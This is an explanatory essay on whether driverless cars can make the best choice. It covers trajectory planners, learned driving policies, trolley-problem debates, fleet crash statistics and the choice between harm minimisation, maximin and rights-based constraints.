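# Can a driverless car always make the best choice? Harm, rights and moral disagreement in driving policy

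## The choice a driverless car faces, and the meanings of "best"

A driverless car is a vehicle whose automated driving system does all the driving, with no human ready to take over. Such cars already carry passengers on public roads. Waymo, one robotaxi company, reports more than 200 million autonomous miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). At any moment the car can take one of several manoeuvres, such as braking in lane, carrying straight on or moving over. Its policy is the general rule that determines which manoeuvre it takes in every situation. Somebody has to decide what goes into that policy, whether a manufacturer, a regulator or the human drivers whose habits a computer learned to copy.

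A driverless car's choice is nearly always easy, because some manoeuvre is safe for everybody. Occasionally the car faces an unavoidable collision, meaning that every manoeuvre still open to it carries a serious risk of hitting someone or something. Its driving policy then determines who bears the risk. Whether a car could always make the best choice depends partly on how it chooses and partly on what "best" means.

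### How a planner picks a manoeuvre

In the traditional design, the driving task passes through five modules: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control (Kapse, 2026, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*). Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. Perception software uses the data to identify things such as a cyclist or the edge of the lane. Prediction software estimates where the cyclist will go in the next few seconds. The planner generates possible movements for the car, scores them and picks one, and control software turns the choice into steering, throttle and braking.

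The moral interest lies mostly in the planner. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, published one with open source code, and it works in four steps:

1. The planner samples many trajectories, a trajectory being an exact path together with the speed along it. (A manoeuvre such as "swerve right" covers a whole family of them.) For each one it estimates the risk to every road user it has detected.
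2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity. A trajectory that exceeds a preset maximum risk drops to a lower level, and the planner looks there only when the higher levels are empty.
3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the highest level that has any.
4. The car starts to follow the cheapest. After a single time step the planner begins again from step 1.

The formula in step 3 is the cost function. A lower cost is better. For a trajectory *u* with no validity problem, Geisslinger and colleagues add up three terms:

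$$J_{\text{total}}(u) = J_{\text{risk}}(u) + J_{\text{comfort}}(u) + J_{\text{mobility}}(u)$$

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The comfort term penalises hard acceleration and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. The mobility term penalises slow progress. If no valid trajectory is left, the planner chooses by risk alone. Other planners use different terms. The example planner in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) has terms for path length, smoothness, clearance from obstacles and traffic rules.

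No version of the formula can give risk infinite weight. A car that tolerated no risk would never pull out, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. So every cost function sets how much safety is traded for progress, even if nobody involved thinks of it that way.

In *Waypoints Matter* (Barbera, Artuñedo and Villagra, 2026), the test planner was allowed 4,000 candidate trajectories for each planning request. With evenly spaced target points along the road, between about 400 and 711 of them were valid on average, depending on the spacing, and from some starting positions none were. A planner on the road needs a fallback for when no candidate is valid, and *CoPlanner* (2025) uses emergency braking for the current cycle. Because other road users may do any of several things, *CoPlanner* scores each surviving candidate against several predicted futures and takes the average. Averaging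 is a decision about how to treat risk, and a more cautious designer could have scored each candidate by its worst predicted future.

NVIDIA's learned planner, described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), took 99 milliseconds to turn input into a plan in road tests, which is fast enough for about ten plans a second. Each plan covers roughly the next six seconds, and the car discards most of it when the next plan arrives.

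### Planners that learn from driving data

Many newer systems have no hand-written formula of this kind. In end-to-end learning, which Xu, Cui and colleagues review in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026), engineers train a neural network to go directly from sensor data to a driving action. They may never write down how much delay a metre of extra clearance is worth, and the trade-off ends up in the network's parameters. Some systems are hybrids. The planner in *VLM-E2E* (2025) still generates candidates and executes the one with the best score, but its scoring function is learned in training.

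In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI team, said the company switched to end-to-end learning partly because "codifying human values is really difficult". His example is a puddle on a two-way road. A programmer can write one rule against entering the oncoming lane and another against driving through puddles, but here the two rules conflict. Which rule should give way depends on whether a car is coming and whether the driver can see far enough to know. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy called the puddle case a "tiny trolley problem". Such problems are common in ordinary traffic, and AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) points out that human drivers constantly weigh things like courtesy and urgency.

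Even if no one writes the formula, the car's choices still reflect values, which come from the training data and the training objective. Elluswamy mentions both in passing when he describes the correct actions for the network to learn as those "that for example the human took or whatever optimized the reward".

In imitation learning, engineers adjust the network until its actions differ as little as possible from those of human drivers in recorded journeys, so human habit is the standard. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) shows two journeys from NAVSIM, a dataset of real driving that many researchers use. In one, a driver in Singapore travels the wrong way in the opposite lane, and in the other, a driver in Las Vegas turns left against the lights. A network that faithfully copies its data will copy these too. Elluswamy was therefore too generous to the data when he wrote, in a post quoted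 in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, that a robot trained this way picks up values in line with people's own. NVIDIA's researchers make the more general point that imitation is only a proxy for whatever the expert was trying to achieve. Recordings also contain very few unavoidable collisions, and what a frightened driver did in the last half second is poor evidence of what that driver values.

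The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the network drives in simulation and receives a numerical reward for good results. Here someone has to write the values down after all, in the reward. Xiaomi's engineers did so in *DriveZero* (2026), where the part of the system that learns to drive trains without any human demonstrations. At each time step the network receives

$$\text{reward} = h + (1-d)\left(g + \frac{q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_6}{H}\right)$$

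The term *h* is a penalty for a serious safety event, which ends the run. If one has happened, *d* equals 1 and everything in the large brackets disappears. The term *g* is a one-time bonus for reaching the goal, and *H* is the length of the run, 110 steps. The six scores *q*, each between 0 and 1, cover safety, compliance with rules, and comfort.

The formula multiplies the six scores, so a zero on any one of them reduces the driving-quality reward for that step to zero, however good the other five are. If the engineers had added the scores instead, a very smooth ride could have made up for poor compliance. Choosing to multiply is therefore a substantive judgement about what may compensate for what. Xu and colleagues also warn that all such rewards can bias what the network learns, because they combine driving's many objectives into one number.

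Companies also combine the approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which a learned model predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories. The model improves in simulation through rewards and penalties. A separate onboard layer then checks each trajectory. According to Waymo's later account, it checks them against physical limits and traffic law. Values can also be built into fixed limits like these, where outsiders can inspect them more easily.

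### The trolley problem and three rules

Discussions of driverless cars often begin with the trolley problem, a thought experiment that Philippa Foot introduced and Judith Jarvis Thomson named. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In Switch, a bystander can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In Bridge, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Both cases trade one life for five, but Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, reports that most philosophers accept diverting the trolley, while most laypeople think pushing the man is wrong. She considers the problem a bad guide to driverless cars because the person at the switch makes one decision and knows exactly what the result will be.

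Her complaint is fair, and a reason to state the rival rules in terms of risk. The rules still come from the same disagreement, which Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) summarizes as one between reducing deaths and respecting individual rights.

Harm minimisation tells the car to choose the manoeuvre with the lowest total expected harm. Expected harm is the sum, over everyone at risk, of the probability of an injury times its severity. For a manoeuvre *m*, where person *i* faces an injury of severity *s* with probability *p*, it is

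$$\text{expected harm}(m) = \sum_i p_i(m)\, s_i(m)$$

A rights-based constraint limits what the car may do to a person, even when breaking the constraint would reduce total harm. One example is a rule that the car must never steer at a bystander to save others.

Maximin ignores the total and looks at whoever is worst placed: the car should make the highest risk that any one person bears as low as possible. (Geisslinger and colleagues use the name for a different rule, which minimises the worst possible injury regardless of its probability.)

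### What "best" can mean

Suppose a driver speeds through a junction at night without looking, and no other car is near. Mason (2013) opens *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* with a case like this and asks whether the driver did anything wrong. The choice was safe given the facts, but it risked lives given the evidence the driver had.

The standard example of the split comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*. Jill is a physician, and her patient John has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She has three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve the condition without completely curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

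If B is in fact the cure, then B is the best drug given all the facts. But Jill should clearly prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best drug given all the facts, because either B or C must be. Nor should she choose the drug most likely to be best, since B and C each have an even chance of that and A has none. Invented values for the outcomes show why. If a full cure is worth 10, relief 8 and death −1,000, and A is certain to bring relief, then A scores 8, while B and C each score 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −495.

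So "ought" has at least two senses. Jill ought to give B in the objective sense, but A in the evidence-relative sense, which Mason calls prospective. The philosopher Fred Feldman considered a case with the same structure and held that the morally right act is still the one that would actually turn out best. Mason sides with the prospective view, but concedes that the example alone does not refute him. She also accepts that people have good reasons to use both senses. Jill, wanting to learn from the case, might later say that B would have been the right drug, while John might say that she was right to play safe.

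A car's policy is in Jill's position because it can respond only to the data that reach the computer. Designers deciding what to write therefore need the evidence-relative sense of "best", while crash investigators, who have the recordings, can use the other sense. Mason distinguishes what an agent actually believes from what a reasonable agent would believe in the same circumstances, and prefers the reasonable version because actual beliefs can be crazy. The same applies to software. If badly designed perception software gives a pedestrian a near-zero chance of being there, driving on may be the best choice by the car's own estimates, but that does not excuse the manufacturer.

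The evidence-relative sense of "best" also does not settle which moral rule to use. The best act in this sense is usually the one with the highest expected value, but Mason notes that something like maximin may be more appropriate when the risks fall disproportionately on one person or group.

Another ambiguity lies between the best single act and the best general policy. Roff stresses that a car makes a sequence of choices under uncertainty, and that what engineers optimise is the policy. In the mathematical model she describes, a partially observable Markov decision process, the car never knows the exact state of the road and works with probabilities over possible states. A policy π assigns an action to each such set of probabilities. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward,

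$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where *r* is the reward at each step and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The best act in a single case can differ from the best policy. Braking hard for a pedestrian who runs into the road is surely the best act at that moment. But Geisslinger and colleagues raise the worry that people who know the car will always stop may start running in front of it on purpose, an effect that no single act of braking has. A policy also runs in every car of a fleet, so the cars repeat the same response whenever the situation recurs, unlike one driver's split-second swerve.

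Finally, a choice can be best by a stated standard or best without qualification. DriveZero scored 95.3 on one NAVSIM benchmark, where the human driver scored 94.8. Anyone with the benchmark's formula and the data can check that the software drove better than the human by that formula, but this does not show that the formula rewards the right things. Similarly, the trajectory with the lowest cost is the best one according to the cost function, and a faster computer will find it more reliably without improving the function. As Roff writes, "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help".

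### Three manoeuvres with fixed numbers

An invented case makes the disagreement between the rules easier to see. A driverless car with one passenger is approaching a crossing when two pedestrians step out against the signal, too close for the car to stop in time. A cyclist is riding lawfully on the right, and a lorry is parked on the left. The planner can still choose between three manoeuvres.

| Manoeuvre | Who is at risk | Risk of death for each person |
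|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | Two pedestrians who stepped out against the signal | 0.20 |
| B: brake and swerve right | One cyclist riding lawfully | 0.30 |
| C: brake and swerve left into the parked lorry | The car's one passenger | 0.35 |

All other risks are zero. The numbers are made up. Death is the only injury in the example, so severity is the same for everyone, and the expected harm of a manoeuvre is the expected number of deaths.

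The figures are also estimates based on the evidence, like Jill's opinion of her drugs. The cyclist would either survive manoeuvre B or not. An investigator might later establish that she would have survived and B would have killed no one, and might find the same of A or C. When the car has to choose, it has only the 0.30 estimate.

Each manoeuvre endangers different people, so switching from one to another always makes somebody worse off. The table also shows that the pedestrians crossed against the signal, the cyclist did nothing wrong, and the passenger chose to get into the car. A sum of the risks leaves out these facts. Two engineers could accept every figure in the table and still disagree about where the car should go.

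## Estimating what each manoeuvre will do, and what better estimates leave open

Better sensors or faster computers would change the estimates in the three-way example, and sometimes that ends the disagreement. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car can brake at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers almost 21 metres before she brakes. She then either hits the pedestrian at about 40 km/h or swerves towards whoever is beside her. A driverless car that reacts in 0.2 seconds stops in just under 15 metres without hitting anyone.

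For that car, braking in lane dominates swerving, meaning that it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The pedestrian is safe either way, and the people beside the car are safer if it stays in its lane. Harm minimisation, maximin and any sensible rights-based constraint all lead to the same choice.

The same would happen in the three-way example if the car had noticed the two pedestrians a second earlier and could stop in time. Their risk under A would fall from 0.20 to zero, while the cyclist's risk under B would still be 0.30 and the passenger's under C 0.35. If earlier braking only cut the pedestrians' risk to 0.05 each, A would still have the lowest total risk and the lowest individual risk, so it would be the best option under both harm minimisation and maximin. But A would not dominate, because the pedestrians would be safer under B or C.

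### What the fleet figures show

Three comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers suggest that this kind of progress is real. The first is a running tally that Waymo keeps on its website. The second, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), is the newest peer-reviewed comparison and comes from Waymo's own research programme. The third, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), is a July preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund.

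| | Driverless miles | Main result, per mile driven | Source of the mileage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 82% fewer crashes with any injury; 95% fewer with a serious injury or death | Waymo |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million, to January 2025 | 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions | Waymo |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | 68% fewer crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police | Waymo |

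All three take the crashes from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The companies do not have to publish their mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types. This method needs no mileage, so it covers every company that files, but it cannot show whether any company's cars crash less often than human drivers do.

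The human crash figures also have to be made comparable. Waymo uses police records for passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues instead read the account of each driverless crash and asked whether an ordinary person would have called the police, setting aside the car's expensive sensors and the well-known company behind it. They judged that only 22% of the crashes would have led to a call.

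Estimates of how much safer driverless cars are depend heavily on what researchers count. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction in police-reportable crashes in San Francisco at 35%. In Austin it found 4% more such crashes, though the sample was small. Waymo's figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction, but that is for injury crashes and covers a longer period. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people can get hurt. Waymo has a good answer to this, which is that airbags go off whether or not anybody is in the car, and crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%.

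There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than the average driver on city streets. The company accepts that its cars have not yet driven enough miles to tell whether the same is true of deaths.

### Why an average cannot vindicate a single choice

None of this shows that a car made the best choice in any particular case. Waymo's percentages imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 predicted by the human benchmark. The total does not show whether another manoeuvre in any of the 183 crashes would have hurt fewer people, or different people.

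Waymo's way of counting makes the problem worse, because it classes each crash by the worst injury anyone in it suffered, as is common in traffic research. A crash that kills two pedestrians and a crash that kills one cyclist each add one to the count of fatal crashes. A fleet that always spared its passengers at the expense of cyclists could have the same crash rate as a fleet that did the reverse.

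The benchmark is also a low standard for judging a single choice, because it includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo defends it as a measure of the status quo, which is reasonable for judging whether robotaxis make a city safer. To compare robotaxis' crash rates with those of sober, attentive drivers, researchers would need to know how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, and nobody has good figures for that.

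To judge one choice, an investigator has to ask what else could have happened in the same few seconds. A collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 gives a rare chance to do so. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, set out the basic facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school and was now empty. It was passing a queue of stopped cars at 17 mph when a nine-year-old girl got out of one of them and hurried across the road, in front of the car she had left and behind a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its right headlight, causing minor injuries.

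Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car had slowed to under 6 mph before it touched her. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both numbers are right, the impact carried less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with that driver, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. Both numbers come from Waymo alone. The NTSB's preliminary account, dated 3 March, confirms the 17 mph and the braking but gives no impact speed or cause.

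Even if the model is accurate, it starts the comparison when the child appears, with the human driver already doing 17 mph. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, objected in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school drop-off beforehand or taken another street. He pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman complains more generally that companies call a crash unavoidable without asking how a competent person would have responded to the risk before it. NHTSA's investigators also asked, when they opened their case in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), whether the car had used appropriate caution so close to a school at that hour.

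A rough calculation from Waymo's own figures supports Koopman. Braking from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square of the speed by 289 − 36 = 253. The same braking, begun at the same spot from 15 mph, would have stopped the car before it reached her, because 15 squared is only 225. The speed limit where she crossed was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The car may have responded better in the last second than any human would have, but a slightly different choice ten seconds earlier could still have prevented the collision.

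Servan (2026) reports in *Waymo invente un “conducteur humain virtuel” pour tester ses voitures autonomes* that Waymo has since built ReD, a "reference driver" that simulates a cautious human. Such a model would address Koopman's point only if the simulated driver also slows down before anyone is in the road.

### Physics, hidden people and undecided people

Faster reactions have a limit, and it is easy to calculate. Take the same car at 50 km/h, braking at 8 m/s², but let the person appear 10 metres ahead. If the car's speed is *v*, its braking *a*, its delay *t* and the distance *d*, then the speed at impact is

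$$v_{\text{hit}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a\,(d - vt)}$$

If the car takes 0.2 seconds to start braking, it covers 2.8 metres before it slows and hits the person at about 32 km/h. With no delay, it hits them at about 21 km/h. A driver who takes more than 0.72 seconds to brake hits them at the full 50 km/h. Reducing the impact speed from 50 to 32 km/h may well save a life, but no computer can reduce it below 21 km/h, because the car needs 12 metres to stop and has only 10. Arriving more slowly would help, but how much to slow down near places that could hide someone is a decision about how to trade safety against travel time.

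The car first detects the person in this example when she is 10 metres away because something had hidden her until then. Cameras, radar and lidar generally cannot detect a person behind a parked van, so a planner can account for her only as a probability. Sensors also have limited range, and the scene has changed by the time the computer has processed a reading, as Roff notes.

Other people's decisions are even harder to predict. A man looking at his phone at the kerb may step out or wait, and if he has not decided, no sensor can detect which he will do. A prediction module can at best give a well-calibrated probability, meaning that of the people it gives a 10% chance of stepping out, one in ten does. What he does may also depend on the car. If it slows down, he may take that as an invitation to cross, so the planner is partly predicting the effect of its own choice.

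### What the planner has no time to calculate

Suppose the probabilities are as good as they can be. The car still has to work out which manoeuvre is best given those probabilities, and this is a hard computational problem in its own right. In the model that Roff describes, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the car holds a belief *b*, its set of probabilities for the possible states *s* of the road. After it takes an action *a* and receives an observation *o*, it updates the belief:

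$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s', a)\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum predicts how the world may have changed, and the factor in front of it corrects that prediction using the sensor readings. Suppose the car estimates a 2% chance that a child is standing behind a van. The sensors then register a flicker under the van, which happens half the time if a child is there and 1% of the time if not. The estimate rises to about 50%. The updated belief summarises everything relevant in the car's past observations, so the car does not need to store them all.

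Finding the best policy is harder than updating a belief, because the planner has to consider every action, every observation that might follow, the best reply to each, and so on. With five manoeuvres and five possible observations at each step, a plan six steps long has 25⁶ branches, or about 244 million. A twelve-step plan has about 60 million billion. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best policy over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast general method for such problems. The proof concerns the worst case, so most street scenes may still be easy, but engineers cannot count on an exact answer in a tenth of a second.

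Engineers approximate instead, using short horizons, limited sets of paths and a few predicted futures. Roff stresses that once they do, they lose the guarantee that the chosen action is optimal. If a planner draws ten possible futures at random, then about nine times in ten it will miss a danger that has a 1% chance of occurring. A planner that scores fixed paths also doesn't count the benefit of getting a better view, for example by creeping forward at a junction before turning.

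Faster chips and better algorithms will narrow this gap, but someone still has to choose the cost function.

### Perfect knowledge in the three-way example

To see what better estimates leave open, suppose the car in the three-way example has unlimited computing speed and knows exactly what each manoeuvre will do. If it brakes in lane (A), both pedestrians die. If it swerves right (B), the cyclist dies. If it swerves left into the lorry (C), the passenger dies.

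| Rule | Manoeuvres it allows |
|---|---|
| Keep the number of deaths as low as possible | B or C |
| Never endanger an uninvolved person | A or C |
| Protect the passenger | A or B |
| Always brake in lane | A |

Counting deaths rules out A, which kills two people, but leaves a tie between B, which kills the cyclist, and C, which kills the passenger. A ban on endangering uninvolved people excludes B, because the cyclist had no part in creating the danger. If the manufacturer has a duty to protect its passengers, that duty excludes C. A simple rule of braking in lane leads to A, despite the extra death.

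Each pair of rules gives a different answer, so combining two of them does not settle the choice. Someone who counts deaths and accepts the ban on endangering uninvolved people must choose C. Someone who counts deaths and accepts the duty to passengers must choose B. Someone who accepts both the ban and the duty must choose A. People who agree on all the facts can therefore hold defensible combinations of views that require different manoeuvres.

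Perfect knowledge makes the choice harder in one respect. In the original estimates, the cyclist's risk and the passenger's differed by 0.05, which was enough for harm minimisation to rank B above C. That difference disappears when the outcomes are known for certain. Maximin does even worse, because every manoeuvre is now certain to kill somebody. The highest individual risk is therefore 1 in each case, and the rule cannot rank the manoeuvres at all.

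A car with flawless sensors still learns that two people are stepping off the kerb only when they step off it. To have slowed down a minute earlier and avoided this position, it would have needed to know about choices that people had not yet made. An example that assumes such knowledge is no longer about a better car.

A stronger objection is that some moral disputes are partly factual. One person may favour braking in lane because she thinks predictable cars cause fewer deaths over the years, while another may favour swerving because he thinks the opposite. Good enough data on whole fleets could settle that dispute, but it would not change the mind of someone who thinks it wrong to steer at a cyclist regardless of the long-run death toll.

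Better sensing can even add moral questions. Once the software can tell a child from a pensioner, its designers have to decide how the planner should treat age, and telling it to ignore age is also a decision. Children are more likely to run into the road, so a car could give them more room simply because it predicts better, and hardly anyone would object. Old people are more likely to die from the same impact, so a planner that estimates injury accurately will tend to steer away from them. If designers count the years of life each person stands to lose, the planner will tend to do the opposite, steering away from the child and towards the pensioner. Some regulators forbid choosing between people by such characteristics at all.

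### Whether crash dilemmas matter

Many engineers and philosophers think cases like this one are a waste of time. They say that the cases are too rare to matter, that real outcomes are uncertain, and that nobody programs a car from moral principles. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, addresses these three objections and a fourth, that society should settle the matter by compromise instead of moral argument.

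The boldest version of the first complaint comes from industry. In August 2026, Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* reported that David Twohig, who used to work with Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth. He argues that a driverless car should in theory never face an accident it cannot prevent.

This is wrong about collisions, because other people create dangers that no car can escape. In a study reported by Waymo, researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The collision in Santa Monica and the 10-metre calculation also suggest that some collisions are unpreventable. However, an unpreventable collision is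 not always a dilemma. A car hit from behind at a red light has no choice to make, and none of these figures measures how often a car could choose between victims.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes a more careful argument, which Keeling discusses. A car going slowly enough to make a meaningful decision can usually stop, and one going too fast to stop probably lacks the control to decide who gets hurt. So dilemmas hardly ever occur, because they require a car that can't stop but can still decide who gets hurt.

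The stopping-distance figures allow a rough check of this. At 50 km/h, with the person 10 metres ahead and a 0.2-second delay, a car that steers instead of braking has about half a second left. Even using all its grip to steer, it moves only about 1.1 metres sideways, a little over half its own width. At 14 metres it could move 2.6 metres, but braking alone would cut the impact to about 13 km/h. Himmelreich is therefore largely right about city traffic, but not about fast roads. At 100 km/h, with someone 40 metres ahead, braking alone still means an impact at about 53 km/h, while the car has time to move up to 6 metres sideways. A swerve that hard could end in a spin, but even half that distance is more than the width of a car. Dilemmas should be rare on city streets and more common at higher speeds, where Waymo has so far driven few miles.

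Keeling argues that dilemmas would be useful to study even if they never happened. No gas is an ideal gas, yet the ideal gas law helps to explain how real gases behave, because it isolates how pressure, volume and temperature depend on each other. Imagined dilemmas can isolate moral considerations in the same way. He uses one to test the idea that avoiding harm is all that counts. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The car can brake and let him slide into the crowd, killing people, or it can accelerate into him, which kills him but deflects the skid away from the crowd. If only harm counts, the car must hit the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks it is clearly allowed to brake, so something besides harm must count, such as the difference between killing and letting die.

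The argument works for anyone who shares his judgement about the motorcyclist. A determined harm-minimiser can say that the judgement is a mistake, and the example alone will not change her mind. But she has to say so openly, and if she is writing a cost function, it is useful to know that she holds this view.

The second complaint is about uncertainty. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids hold that reasoning about risks is categorically different from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling replies with the standard theory of decisions under risk. The car does not know which of several possible worlds ω it is in. It has a degree of confidence *cr* in each, and each action leads to an outcome *x* in each world, with a value *u*. One common rule is to choose the action with the highest expected value:

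$$\arg\max_{a}\sum_i cr(\omega_i)\,u(x_i)$$

Uncertainty affects *cr*. Trolley cases are meant to help with *u*, which is about which things are good or bad and by how much. That question is the same whether or not the outcome is certain. In the three-way example, giving the car perfect knowledge put all its confidence on one world and left only *u* to argue about.

Keeling's reply is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out a third ingredient, the rule that combines the other two. Whether to maximise expected value or protect the person at greatest risk is itself a moral question, and cases with certain outcomes cannot test it. Maximin, the rule that protects the person at greatest risk, favours one manoeuvre when the risks are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.35, but it cannot decide between three certain deaths. The imagined cases therefore need to include risk. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone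 Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, suggest a trolley whose switch has only an 80% chance of working, and the original version of the three-way example also includes probabilities for this reason.

The complaint about engineering is the most serious of the three. Himmelreich observes that trolley cases suggest a set of explicit rules, while much of the software in a modern car learns from data. Roff adds that a learning system would need hundreds or thousands of training episodes to learn the right response to a dilemma. She mentions researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who let a drone crash 11,500 times to teach it to navigate.

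Some philosophers have written algorithms that take in a dilemma and return the permitted action. Derek Leben's, for instance, compares everyone's chances of survival under each action and picks the action for which the lowest chance is highest. Keeling agrees that the engineering objection rules out using trolley cases in this way, partly because the car will not have reliable survival figures. But he distinguishes how an agent decides from what makes a decision right. A utilitarian may think that an act is right if it produces the most happiness and still advise people not to calculate happiness all day, because they would do it badly. Similarly, engineers can use moral philosophy to understand what matters in a collision without getting their code from it.

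Basl and Behrends think both camps have misunderstood what the designers of a learned system are choosing. The designers choose a training regime, which affects the car's behaviour everywhere, rather than what the car does in one crash. Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers on the same team. One wants to fill half the training data with unavoidable collisions because getting those right is so important. The other wants none, because the car will hardly ever meet one and the extra training could make it worse at ordinary driving.

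Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet with ordinary training gets into ten unavoidable collisions in a given period and kills two people in each, or twenty in all. With crash training, it handles each collision better and kills an average of 1.5 people. But its everyday driving is slightly worse, so it gets into fifteen such collisions and kills 22.5 people in all. Two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible should apply the lesson of the trolley case to the choice of training. They should then choose ordinary training, even though they know the car will sometimes drive into the larger group.

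This is the best argument in the dispute, and it explains why a judgement about one crash can't settle a driving policy. But it depends on the trade-off being real. If engineers can add a separate fallback that acts only when no safe path is left, without making ordinary driving worse, they have to decide what the fallback should do. Some planners already have one. When the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues runs out of valid trajectories, it ranks manoeuvres by risk alone, which is a moral rule for emergencies.

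The argument does not remove the need for a principle either. The two programmers could settle their disagreement by counting because they had already agreed to count lives. If one of them had thought that killing a cyclist on the pavement was worse than failing to save a jaywalker, they would have had to settle that before they could say which training regime was better. The same question comes up in ordinary driving. When a car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian will probably stay where she is, how hard it should brake depends on how much her small risk weighs against the passenger's comfort and the safety of the driver behind.

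## Choosing what to minimise: total harm, the worst individual risk, or a mix

The simplest way to weigh one person's risk against another's is to add up everyone's risk and pick the manoeuvre with the smallest total. This is called harm minimisation. The total is the expected harm, which counts each possible injury according to its probability and severity.

In the three-way example, braking in lane (A) gives each of two pedestrians a 0.20 risk of death, or 0.40 expected deaths in total. Swerving towards the cyclist (B) would result in 0.30 expected deaths, and swerving into the parked lorry (C) in 0.35. The car should therefore swerve towards the cyclist.

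The obvious argument for minimising total harm is that fewer people die. If a fleet met the same emergency a thousand times, about 400 people would die if it always braked (A) and about 300 if it always chose B. Another argument appeals to self-interest, and the economist John Harsanyi gave a general version of it in the 1950s. Suppose someone knows she will be one of the four people in the example, with an equal chance of being each. Her own risk of death is a quarter of the total, or 0.10 under A, 0.075 under B and 0.0875 under C, so she would choose B, as would anyone else in her position. Real road users, though, know more about which position they are likely to be in. A woman who cycles to work every day and never takes a robotaxi has a selfish reason to prefer a different rule.

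### What goes into the total

Putting a number on severity requires deciding how bad one injury is compared with another. Suppose that manoeuvre B, swerving towards the cyclist, also gives her a 0.40 chance of a serious injury that she survives. If designers count such an injury as a tenth of a death, B scores 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34 and is still the best manoeuvre. If they count it as a fifth of a death, B scores 0.38, and the car should swerve into the lorry instead. Doctors know how often such injuries leave people disabled, but no medical finding determines what fraction of a death they amount to.

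Geisslinger and colleagues, whose planner mixes several moral principles, tried to avoid part of this decision. They declined to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, and based their harm scale on the probability of an injury that doctors would class as serious or worse. A broken thigh and a death both meet that threshold, so the scale treats them alike. Treating them alike is still a position on how to compare death with injury, and it is not obviously a good one.

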